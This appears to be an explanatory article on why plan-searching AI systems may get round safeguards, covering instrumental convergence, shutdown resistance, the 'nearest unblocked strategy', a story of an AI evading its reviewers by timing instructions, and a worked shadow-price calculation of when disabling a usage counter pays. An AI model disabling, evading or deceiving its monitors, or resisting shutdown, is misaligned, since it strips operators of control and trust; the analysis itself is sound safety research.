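# Why thorough plan search finds ways around safeguards

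## What a plan search is and what the claim about safeguards says

In artificial intelligence, a plan search is a procedure that generates possible courses of action, scores each one and keeps the one with the best score. Chess programs and some robots choose their actions this way, and developers now build the same procedure around language models, the systems behind chatbots. People who run such a system usually limit what it may do, for example by capping its spending or having a person approve certain steps. Some AI safety researchers argue that a thorough enough search will tend to find ways around such limits, because a plan that gets around a limit can score higher than any plan that respects it. The argument is a special case of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

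### How a plan search works

A plan is a sequence of actions that a system could carry out, or a rule for choosing actions ("if a job fails, start it again on another machine"). The simplest search over plans fits in about a dozen lines of code. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a software platform for research on planning, gives an example called predictive sampling. The program starts from a single sequence of actions and makes many variants of it by adding random noise. A model of the world predicts a score for each variant, and the program returns the variant with the best score. A plan search needs only candidates, a score, a horizon and a selection rule, and this program has all four. The horizon here is the length of the sequences, so whatever would happen after the last action has no effect on the choice.

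Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, ran a more elaborate version on simulated tasks such as pushing a block to a target position. Their planner drew 300 random action sequences, predicted the scene each would produce, and scored each sequence by the distance between its predicted scene and an image of the goal. It kept the best 30, shifted its random draws towards them and drew 300 more, for up to 30 rounds. This gives up to 9,000 candidates for one decision, each covering five steps, or 25 ticks of the simulator's clock. The search is thorough in the number of plans it considers, but every plan is a string of small movements. None edits the image of the goal or stops the simulator, because the list of possible actions includes neither. The breadth of a search therefore depends on how many kinds of plan it considers as well as how many plans.

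Plan search takes more forms with language models, because an action can be any command the model can write. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model agents (programs in which a language model takes actions as well as producing text), describes methods in which the model generates several candidate plans and a vote, a score or a check picks one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of selection to whole attempts at a task. Agents made several attempts, a language model compared them in pairs and scored them, and the system submitted the winner. The method solved 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, which an agent does by typing commands to a computer. A perfect judge choosing among all the attempts on the benchmark's leaderboard would have reached 98.9%.

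Much of what can go wrong in a plan search comes from the difference between the available judge and a perfect one. The search ranks plans by a score, which may differ from what the designers want. In one case that Kwok and colleagues describe, two attempts both produced a faster version of a slow database query. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other built a new database and never checked its answer against the real one. When the researchers gave their judge pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, its best set-up picked the successful one 78.3% of the time.

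How far ahead the score looks matters as much as what it measures. artint.info's *1.5 Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook of artificial intelligence, sorts planners by horizon. A myopic planner looks one step ahead, a finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, an indefinite-horizon planner looks to the end of its task, whenever that comes, and an infinite-horizon planner plans to go on forever. Getting around a restriction often has drawbacks at first and benefits later, so the same plan can be rejected under a short horizon and chosen under a long one. However, Maes and colleagues note that prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows, which can spoil the chosen plan. They add that their method is not guaranteed to find the best possible plan. In practice, a search always picks the best of the plans it generated, judged by its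 own forecasts.

### Safeguards and the three forms of circumvention

A safeguard is anything people put in place to limit what a system does, such as a cap, an approval step, a monitor or an off switch. There are three ways to get around a safeguard.

Someone who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because cooking keeps setting it off has *disabled* a safeguard. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and speeds up once past it has *evaded* one, since the camera still works but doesn't record the speeding. A teenager who talks the family into moving a curfew from ten to midnight has *changed what the safeguard requires*, and can then come home at half past eleven without breaking it.

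Circumvention in this sense need not be wrong, and the teenager may have had a good case. It can be hard to tell from obedience, because the camera also records nothing when a driver keeps to the limit for the whole journey. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) mathematically modelled a supervisor that overrides an agent's actions, and distinguished two strategies for avoiding the override. The agent can steer the world towards situations where the override interferes less, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. Alternatively, it can choose, at each moment, actions that do not trigger the override. The second strategy includes both honest compliance and disguise, and only someone who knows what the safeguard is for can tell which has happened.

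### An example: the job scheduler

Suppose a company has an agent that schedules computing jobs. The company allows it 16 machine-hours a day, where a machine-hour is one machine running for one hour. A separate program enforces this cap by counting the hours and stopping jobs when the count reaches 16. The agent's score is the net value of its work, which is the value of the finished jobs minus the cost of running them. The score doesn't include the cap. Each morning the agent generates candidate schedules, predicts the net value of each, and carries out the one with the highest prediction.

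Most candidates differ only in which jobs run and in what order. But if the agent's tools reach beyond the job queue, a few candidates may contain other steps, such as stopping the counting program, running work where the program does not count it, or getting the figure of 16 raised by asking a manager or changing a setting.

### The four conditions

The claim about safeguards is that the search will return a plan of this sort when four things are true together:

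1. The safeguard lowers the best attainable score.
2. Some available plan gets round the safeguard at an acceptable cost, meaning one that leaves part of the gain intact.
3. The search generates that plan.
4. The score does not count the circumvention itself as bad enough to outweigh the gain.

If all four conditions hold, the conclusion follows almost directly. The search has found a plan that circumvents the safeguard and scores higher than every compliant plan, so the selection rule returns that plan or another circumvention that scores even higher. The interesting disagreements are about how often the conditions hold, and any one of them can fail even when the other three hold.

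On a quiet day, when only 12 machine-hours of jobs are worth running, the cap doesn't limit the agent, and removing it would not improve any plan. On a busy day, the cap stops the agent from running some worthwhile jobs. Economists call the value of one more allowed hour the cap's shadow price.

Removing a safeguard also has to work better than the best plan that leaves it alone, which is a much higher bar than working better than doing nothing. Stopping the counting program, for example, might use up machine time or set off an alarm that ends all work until the next morning. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI safety, warns against the common mistake of comparing a plan only with doing nothing. Its example is a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco, which may well be better than staying at home but is worse than a $400 ticket.

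Designers can make one route harder and leave others easy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for language-model agents, reports a study in which checks on single actions blocked 94% of unsafe ones. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result fits the claim, but it is weak support for a general conclusion because it comes from one study of customer-service-style transactions. Dantas and colleagues call for a replication.

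Whether the search generates a plan is separate from whether the plan would work. The scheduler's account may have permission to stop the counting program, but if its search only reorders jobs, it will never generate a plan to do so. People who accept the claim expect this protection to weaken as systems become more general. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues that if a machine used a general search for ways to fetch coffee, and the search were capable enough, it would also search for ways to avoid being shut down, because the machine can't fetch coffee when it is off. This is an argument about what "general" means and isn't based on measurements.

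Finally, the score can include a deduction for circumvention. If the company subtracts a large enough sum whenever the agent stops the counting program, plans that stop it will score too low to be chosen. But the deduction covers only what the designers managed to describe. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when a penalty rules out the best plan, the next best is often a similar plan that falls just outside the penalty's wording, much as firms respond to a new law by doing the nearest thing it still permits. The argument applies to settings with many possible plans. In noughts and crosses, one can check every square and confirm that no other is equivalent to the centre, but the ways of using a computer without adding to a counter are harder to list. In the comments under the article, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody sensible would build a system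 that maximizes one thing minus a list of forbidden methods, because such a design looks hopeless for many other reasons. That is a fair prediction about careful designers of advanced systems, but a scheduler with a value function and a few penalties is ordinary engineering.

The four conditions assume that the search also finds the best compliant plan. A search that misses that plan can return a circumvention even on the quiet day, because the circumvention was the best plan it found.

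The conditions do not include malice, fear of being switched off or a wish for freedom. Arbital compares the mistake of looking for such a motive to supposing that everyone on an aeroplane must enjoy buying plane tickets, when the passengers bought them to get somewhere. The process does not need a mind either. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* points out that natural selection has produced spiders that weave webs to catch prey. It did so without forecasts or a model of the world, by retaining designs that had reproduced. Selection by past results can therefore substitute for selection by forecast, as long as the surroundings stay the same.

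The claim requires some kind of selection, which behaviour alone may not reveal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. When a language model writes down one plan and follows it, an observer cannot tell from the plan whether the model weighed others.

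### Limits inside the search and mechanisms in the world

Designers can impose a cap of 16 machine-hours in two ways. They can write the scheduler so that it considers only schedules that add up to 16 machine-hours or less. Then no candidate exceeds the cap by the scheduler's count, and no schedule can act on the cap itself. Or they can leave the search alone and have a separate program stop the jobs, as in the example. That program runs on a computer, under an account, with a settings file and a method of counting. A plan whose actions reach any of these can change what the program does.

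Mathematical work often assumes that a safeguard blocks forbidden actions completely. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023), which deals with agents that learn from rewards under a supervisor, assumes the supervisor is "omnipotent", meaning that the agent takes a forbidden action with probability zero. Langlois and Everitt's model allows for less complete control. In it, what actually happens depends on both the agent's rule for choosing actions and the state of the world, so an agent can earn more reward by moving to states where the supervisor interferes less.

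Even so, a safeguard that sits in the world does not always become a target. Langlois and Everitt proved that whether it does depends on the learning method. Methods that keep whichever rule earns the most reward, such as evolution strategies, can favour rules that get round the override. Q-learning, a standard method, learns to ignore it. Q-learning values each action on the assumption that the best possible action will come next, even if the supervisor would block that next action. The supervisor therefore doesn't lower its estimates, and removing the supervisor wouldn't raise them. In terms of the four conditions, the safeguard may lower the reward that the agent collects without lowering the score that the search compares.

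Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* draws a similar line for much more capable systems. Limiting means that the system does not think or act in a domain. Opposing means putting a barrier in its way in case it tries, which the article treats only as a fallback. Limits inside the search are only as good as the search's description of the world. If one scheduled job can start further jobs, a schedule may total 16 machine-hours by the scheduler's accounting but actually use 40. The problem is worse for a general-purpose system, since any accurate model of its surroundings will include the off switch. The article says it is unclear how to keep such knowledge out of the system's plans.

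### Kinds of evidence

Theorems and worked optimization problems can show what follows once the conditions hold, but not whether a real system meets them. Records of regulated firms show organisations with real money at stake weighing the cost of following a rule against the cost of getting round it, but firms, unlike scheduling programs, have lawyers and reputations to protect. Evolutionary searches have exploited flaws in simulators without having anything that resembles intent. Researchers tend to write up the striking cases, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. Experiments on language-model agents can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, but they take place in environments that the experimenters built. Incidents in AI development and use come from outside the laboratory, but they often leave it unclear whether the system searched for a way round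 the safeguard or found one by accident.

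## How the claim was made, from 1960 to 2026

Writers developed the claim that a thorough search gets around safeguards in lectures and essays, well before anyone had a system to test it on. Most reasoned from imagined cases, such as a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged. A few also cited a theorem or an observation, but this evidence usually supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

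### Fast machines and literal wishes

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the idea that people can always step in and correct a machine because they built it. He argued that a machine may work so fast that its operators understand its method only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. They may have a working stop control but not know that they should use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because they get no signal of where their limbs are. In his example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

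Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, its purpose had better be the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected something similar from a machine that learned to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice everything the country cares about to win on points.

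Wiener's one observation came from draughts programs of the time, which learned from their own games. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person had not foreseen. The rest of his case was argument, and in it he didn't describe a machine that works against its own stop control. In his bottle factory example, the switch would work if someone pressed it in time.

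Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a case in which the control itself fails. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until an outcome specified by its user occurs. The user can also set a probability of reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1%, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to show tails as heads.

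The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother would instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck.

The pump also has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, which should steer the pump away from results the user would regret. In the story, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes the user first. A future in which the user can't press the button scores as well as one in which the user has no reason to press it. The designers cared about regret but penalized only the button press, so a selection process with no motives was able to disable their safeguard.

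A reader of the essay later objected that the pump only multiplies the odds that events already have, rather than jumping to the highest-scoring future. Suppose an ordinary rescue has a chance of 1 in 10 and a suitable explosion 1 in a million. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the settings weight it more than 100,000 times as heavily as the rescue. With milder settings, the user would most likely see a fire crew arrive. Whether the disaster happens therefore depends on the strength of the pump's selection as well as the outcome it is set to select.

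Yudkowsky also explained why designers would fail to foresee such plans. People discard plans with terrible side effects, such as blowing up the building, before they are aware of having thought of them. He had some evidence for this from biology. Some early biologists had expected that selection in favour of small populations would produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and that it doesn't predict that a very capable AI would misunderstand what people want. The difficulty he had in mind is getting the AI to want it too.

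### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning directly to AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives". He defined these as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A chess robot can't play chess while it is off, so a plan that lets someone switch it off scores very low by the robot's own measure. By the same reasoning, the robot would gather resources and protect its goal from being changed.

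The paper's argument covers barriers as well as off switches. In a March 2008 presentation, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) considered two ways to stop a system from rewriting itself. Designers could deny it access to its own code, but if rewriting served its goal, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Or they could add a penalty to its score, giving it a kind of revulsion against changing its code. It might then build a separate program to do the improved computation, or add a layer on top of its code and change only the layer. Omohundro thought both methods were hopeless against self-improvement, and advised designers to accept that such systems will improve themselves and to take care over their goals. The qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" is therefore a smaller concession than it seems, because he did not expect the obvious countermeasures to work.

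Omohundro based his argument for the drives on the expected utility theorem. It states that an agent whose choices never let others exploit it must act as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will pay to travel in circles. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and improve itself would remove such flaws and become a consistent maximizer. But the theorem doesn't limit what the utility function may value, so an agent could consistently prefer futures in which people control its off switch. To conclude that the chess robot would resist being switched off, one has to assume that its goal covers chess and leaves out the switch.

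Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when you are off, you should try to avoid being turned off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object. The claim is persuasive partly because it compares only being on with being off. It establishes the first of the four conditions for circumvention, that the off switch lowers the best attainable score. It leaves open whether the robot could stop people using the switch without losing more than it gains, and whether its search would ever find a way to do so.

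*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so more computing power can't lead it to strategies in the outside world. This is correct about chess programs, but it doesn't apply to an agent that types commands, because that agent's search space includes the computer it runs on. The post itself brings up the case of algorithms with an extended search space.

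In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the list of drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance that an agent achieves its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together they allow some prediction of what a very capable system would do even when nobody knows its goal.

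Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. His own list has five entries: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. The list doesn't include getting round safeguards, but an off switch threatens self-preservation, a spending cap limits resources, and an attempt to correct the system's goals conflicts with keeping them intact. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a restatement on Omohundro's website, gives an example of that last conflict. A chess robot would resist a change that made it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. The paper also allows for exceptions, such as a system very short of money, which might accept payment for changing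 its goals if the alternative was worse for the goals it already had.

Bostrom stated the thesis with more qualifications than many later summaries include. The argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. More technology or resources may not be worth the effort of acquiring them, and he said nobody fully understood how the presence of rivals complicates matters. He also thought people could predict an agent's intermediate aims but not its methods, which might be ones nobody had thought of. He concluded that an agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. It might cooperate, but only as long as it expected cooperation to produce the most digits. He supported these claims with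 argument and examples, and offered no measurements of any system.

### Patching the goal

In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky argued on Arbital that if programmers try to fix a score by adding what it leaves out, the search will move to the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it begins to consider plans it could not think of before. The programmers notice each new plan before the AI carries it out, and they add a penalty.

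| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Giving people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Developing a new drug that is not on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Building a separate machine to administer heroin | Machines in general forcing heroin on people |
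| Paying humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will |
| Running an advertising campaign for heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the last patch the AI goes back to the rubbish, and all seems well. It keeps improving until it can stop the programmers from editing it. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

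Let U₁ be the original score and X₁ the plan that does best on it. The programmers add a penalty P₁ that covers X₁, for example −100 whenever the AI administers heroin, so the new score is U₂ = U₁ + P₁. Among the plans the AI can think of at that stage, the best one under U₂ looks acceptable. When the AI can think of more plans, the best one becomes X₂, which differs from X₁ only as much as it must to avoid P₁. This pattern would be hard to catch because each patch works on the plans available when the programmers test it, and passing a test at one level of ability is weak evidence that the patch will work at the next.

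The article states three preconditions. First, the system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that can turn up a similar plan when one is blocked. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning it has too many neighbouring plans for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value in that domain. Chess is rich, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of a win. In the job scheduler's case, "16 hours on this counter" is exact, but "no more computing than the company would agree to" is closer to what the company wants, and it isn't exact.

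Apart from the story, the article's evidence is how firms respond to new laws, and it admits that humans obeying the law "make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". The story assumes that the AI keeps gaining ability and that each new plan is bad, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. Yudkowsky still concluded that an AI should be limited to a list of approved kinds of plan, rather than allowed any kind that isn't on a list of banned ones.

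Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he doubted anyone would build such a system. He also read the argument as a good reason to give up on designs that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. If people want something they can't define, he wrote, they will have to build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined. He expected reasonable researchers to work on designs that either succeed or fail for subtle reasons, and he wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

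Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced systems would choose by consequences or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He expected Christiano to say they wouldn't and to cite approval-directed agents, a design in which the system does whatever its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would also turn out to be maximizing something once somebody filled in the details. He offered to edit the article to say that the problem arises from maximizing in a rich domain where nobody can write down the values precisely.

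Present practice partly supports each of them. Developers of language-model agents mostly do not write down a goal and subtract penalties from it, which fits Christiano's expectation. But they sometimes take a maximum over a rich space by generating many attempts and submitting the one that a judge scores highest, as Kwok and colleagues did with computer tasks.

A companion article sets out the non-adversarial principle, which Arbital defines as building a system so that it and its operators never come into conflict. Safeguards are still worth having, just as a nuclear plant has a containment shell although nobody plans for the core to melt. But designers who rely on safeguards are letting the AI search for a way out and hoping it finds none. This approach fails if the search includes a kind of plan that the designers never imagined.

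The unwanted search may be part of a wanted one, as with the machine whose general search for ways to get coffee also covers ways to avoid shutdown. The article traces this problem through successive fixes to a shutdown button. If designers reward the AI for the button's existence, it does best when the button exists and nobody presses it. If they also reward it for the button being pressed whenever the humans want that, it does best when the humans don't want to press it. If they also reward it for shutting down after a press, it can first create another agent to fetch the coffee. The article calls a full solution a major open problem. These are deductions about hypothetical scores, and they assume a very capable search. A search that stops at the first good route to the coffee machine may never reach plans that involve the button.

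### Deception, and the case in 2025

By 2023 some researchers at AI companies were proposing to train systems not to be deceptive, which would build the restriction into how the systems think. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that this faces the same problem. If misleading its overseers would help a system reach its goal, that is a fact about the world, and a general problem-solver finds and uses such facts. Training can make the system avoid thoughts it recognizes as deceptive, but misleading the overseers would still help it reach its goal.

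Soares told a story to show how this might happen. An AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory has learned to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. It notices that long instructions cause delays. The delays come from people reviewing the instructions, but the AI shuts down any thought about that. Another part of the AI notices that work on the problem keeps stalling, and it restates the problem as an abstract puzzle, a technique that has worked well elsewhere. The solution is to send the instructions at a time and in an order that attract less scrutiny. The AI has then evaded its reviewers without having a thought that its training would have marked as deceptive. Training could not remove the habit of restating problems without crippling the AI's ability to solve them.

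He called the story fanciful and said he did not expect real systems to think this way. He claimed that any set of mental tools flexible enough for hard scientific work could combine in a similar way. He saw two solutions. Designers could ensure that deceiving the operators would never help the AI with any of its goals, or they could understand its thinking well enough to ensure that it never combines its tools like that. He thought the second would take far more understanding than advocates of the training approach supposed.

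The main objection in the comments was that the story's setup favored its conclusion. Its AI wants to finish the laboratory work and applies all its intelligence to that, while its aversion to deception is only a reflex. If it also had an equally strong wish to act with integrity, one that it endorsed on reflection, it would use its intelligence for that too, looking for subtle ways a plan might mislead people and feeling relieved to catch them. This would meet the fourth condition in a general way, because the system would work out for itself what counts as circumvention instead of depending on a list.

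The objector agreed that nobody knows how to produce such a wish reliably. Another commenter replied that a system would have to be coherent and able to reflect on itself before it could have one, and that these same abilities would make it dangerous if the attempt failed. The objection weakens any claim that deception is unavoidable, but it does not refute Soares's narrower point that punishing visible deception may fail to produce the wish.

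Yudkowsky and Soares put the whole case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the online supplement's page on instrumental convergence, they suppose a superintelligence with many strange goals, none of which is best served by people being alive and free. It doesn't hate anyone, but it would still want to avoid shutdown, much as drivers with different destinations all need to refuel.

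The supplement describes some pressures that the chess robot did not face. People might build a rival superintelligence at any moment, so the AI has a deadline that it does not control. It prefers fast plans, because they give less time for something to go wrong, and plans that leave few important decisions to other agents. Approval steps conflict with this last preference because they exist to give someone else a decision. The AI is expected to avoid anything that might provoke a shutdown until copies of it are running out of people's sight, and eventually to remove people's ability to interfere.

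Yudkowsky and Soares reach this list by imagining what they would do in the AI's position, which they call an exercise in perspective-taking. They say these steps would help with "almost" any goal, and they stress the "almost" because they accept that a superintelligence could care about people. Rob Bensinger and Alex Turner have disagreed on a separate question, which is what share of plans for hard goals would be dangerous. The forecast is also hard to check, because an AI of the kind described would hide its activities until the last step, and its good behaviour while people were watching would look the same as that of an AI with no such plans.

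## The price of a restriction in an optimization problem

Omohundro's chess robot loses everything when someone switches it off, but most safeguards take away only part of an agent's score, and the essays gave no way to calculate how much. Optimization theory does this for any restriction written as a number, such as a spending cap. It uses the restriction's shadow price, which is how much the best attainable score would rise if one more unit were permitted. Economists have estimated shadow prices for rules on banks and carmakers. A positive shadow price means that the safeguard lowers the best attainable score, which is the first of the four conditions for circumvention.

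### Deriving the price

Suppose that on a busy day the job scheduler earns a net value of 20√h − h from h machine-hours. The first term is the value of the finished jobs, which grows more slowly as h increases because the scheduler runs the most valuable jobs first. The second term is the cost of the machines, at 1 per hour. Under the cap of 16 hours, the scheduler does best by using all 16, for a net value of 80 − 16 = 64.

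To find the price of the cap, replace it with a fee. The scheduler may use as many hours as it likes, but it pays λ for each hour above 16 and receives λ for each hour below. Its score becomes

L(h, λ) = 20√h − h − λ(h − 16).

Mathematicians call this expression the Lagrangian and λ the Lagrange multiplier. The scheduler keeps adding hours until one more would earn only what it costs, which happens when 10/√h − 1 − λ = 0. The right fee λ makes it stop at 16 hours without being forced to. Putting h = 16 into the equation gives λ = 10/4 − 1 = 1.5.

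This fee is also the shadow price. With a single variable that is easy to see, since 1.5 is the slope of the net value at 16 hours. A real schedule has many parts, and a higher cap might change all of them. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general result for a cost to be minimized. For a score to be maximized, let V(x) be the net value of a schedule x, H(x) the hours it uses, c the cap, x*(c) the best schedule under that cap and p(c) its score. The argument has three steps:

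1. A slightly higher cap changes the score only by changing the best schedule, so dp/dc = ∇V · dx*/dc. Here ∇V lists how fast the net value changes with each part of the schedule.
2. At the best schedule, ∇V = λ∇H. An extra hour is worth the same amount, λ, wherever the scheduler spends it. Otherwise it could raise the score by moving an hour from one job to another.
3. The best schedule uses the whole cap, so one more permitted hour means one more hour of work: ∇H · dx*/dc = 1.

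Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives dp/dc = λ. This is a case of the envelope theorem, and it lets us calculate how much a slightly higher cap would improve the best score without working out the new schedule. With a cap of 17, the best score is 65.46, so the extra hour adds 1.46, close to the predicted 1.5.

A companion rule, complementary slackness, requires that λ(16 − h) = 0 at the best schedule, so either the scheduler uses every permitted hour or the price is zero. On the quiet day, four of the 16 hours are left over, so the price is zero. But the price can also be zero when no hours are left over. If the cap on the busy day were exactly 100, the scheduler would use all 100 hours and have no use for another, so the price would be zero. An agent that is always at its limit may therefore have nothing to gain from a higher one.

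### One more hour, or no cap at all

With no cap, the scheduler would run 100 hours and score 200 − 100 = 100, which is 36 more than it scores with the cap. Multiplying the price of 1.5 by the 84 extra hours gives 126, or 3.5 times the actual gain, because the price falls as the cap rises.

| Cap (hours) | Best score | Price of one more hour | Gain from removing the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1.50 | 36 |
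| 25 | 75 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 36 | 84 | 0.67 | 16 |
| 64 | 96 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 100 or more | 100 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the gain comes from the first 20 extra hours. A scheduler that could get its cap raised to 36 by asking a manager would then gain much less by stopping the counting program.

The figure of 126 is still an upper limit on the gain. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves, for a standard model of agents that act step by step under a limit, that loosening the limit never gains more than the price times the amount of loosening. The same reasoning works for the scheduler. At a fee of 1.5, no number of hours scores above 64, and 100 hours would score 100 − 126 = −26. The net value of any amount of work is therefore at most 64 plus 1.5 for each hour above 16.

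The ceiling can fail when work comes in large lumps. If the only job still waiting needs 24 hours in one block, a 17th hour adds nothing, but 24 more hours would let the agent run the whole job. The proof avoids this by letting the agent choose between policies at random, so that one more hour on average gives it a 1 in 24 chance of running the job. Searches over single plans often can't randomize this way. Lee warns more generally that in problems of irregular shape, a multiplier may not describe the best solution overall. A designer who raises a cap slightly and sees no change can't conclude that the agent would gain nothing if the cap were removed.

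Overlapping safeguards also make the price ambiguous. Suppose the company's billing system stops jobs at 16 hours too. Any two prices that add up to 1.5 then satisfy the equations, but loosening only one limit gains nothing, because the other still holds. The scheduler could still gain 36, but only by getting around both limits.

### The price in training

Developers use the same mathematics to train agents under safety limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual model, a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward r and incurs a cost c, which might be 1 whenever a robot enters an unsafe area. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Later rewards and costs count for less. The agent needs a policy π,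 a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward J(π) while keeping the expected total cost J_c(π) at or below a limit d.

The Lagrangian is J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d). For a fixed λ, maximizing it is ordinary training with the reward r − λc in place of r. The algorithm then adjusts λ as training goes on:

λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d),

where α is a small step size and λ never goes below zero. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

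In the scheduler example, 16 hours is now a limit on average use, the price starts at zero and α is 0.01. The scheduler first chooses 100 hours, which is 84 over the limit, so the price rises to 0.84. At that price it chooses about 30 hours. The price then rises to about 0.98, and use falls to about 26 hours. The changes get smaller as the price settles at 1.5 and use settles at 16 hours.

*SHAPO* (2026), which proposes a method for exploring safely, calls this use of an adjustable multiplier common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the multiplier as economists do, as the rate at which the best value would improve if the constraint were relaxed. In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to collect facts that a language model needs to answer a question, with separate prices on changes to the collection, steps taken and the amount of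 text passed to the model. One agent adds a fact only if its estimated usefulness exceeds the price of the change.

A price controls the agent's use of a resource, but it can also increase what the agent gains from a faulty meter. At 1.5 per hour, the scheduler pays 24 for its 16 hours and keeps 40 of its 64. If it could run jobs that the counting program missed, it would pay nothing and keep the full 100. Hiding its hours would gain it 60, compared with 36 under a plain cap, because the fee applies to every hour and the cap affects only the hours above 16.

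### When a price becomes an incentive

A positive shadow price does not by itself lead a system to act. A spreadsheet's solver can list the shadow price of every constraint next to its answer, and a person who reads the list may decide to rent more machines. The solver will not try to, because the cap on machines is a limit inside its search. Similarly, the agents that Zhao and colleagues trained can add or delete a link between facts, follow a path, turn back, select text or stop, but none of these actions changes a budget, however high its price. This protection depends on the search enforcing the limit, and an evolved program has ignored its memory budget.

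The price becomes an incentive when the agent's model includes an action that changes the restriction. The relevant figure is then the total gain after costs. Suppose that stopping the counting program costs the scheduler 4 in machine time and works with probability q. If it fails, an alarm ends all work for the day and the scheduler loses its 64. The expected advantage over compliance is

36q − 4 − 64(1 − q),

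which is positive only if q is above 68%. Someone who used the marginal estimate of 126 in place of 36 would put the threshold at about 36%, and would expect circumvention in many cases where it does not pay.

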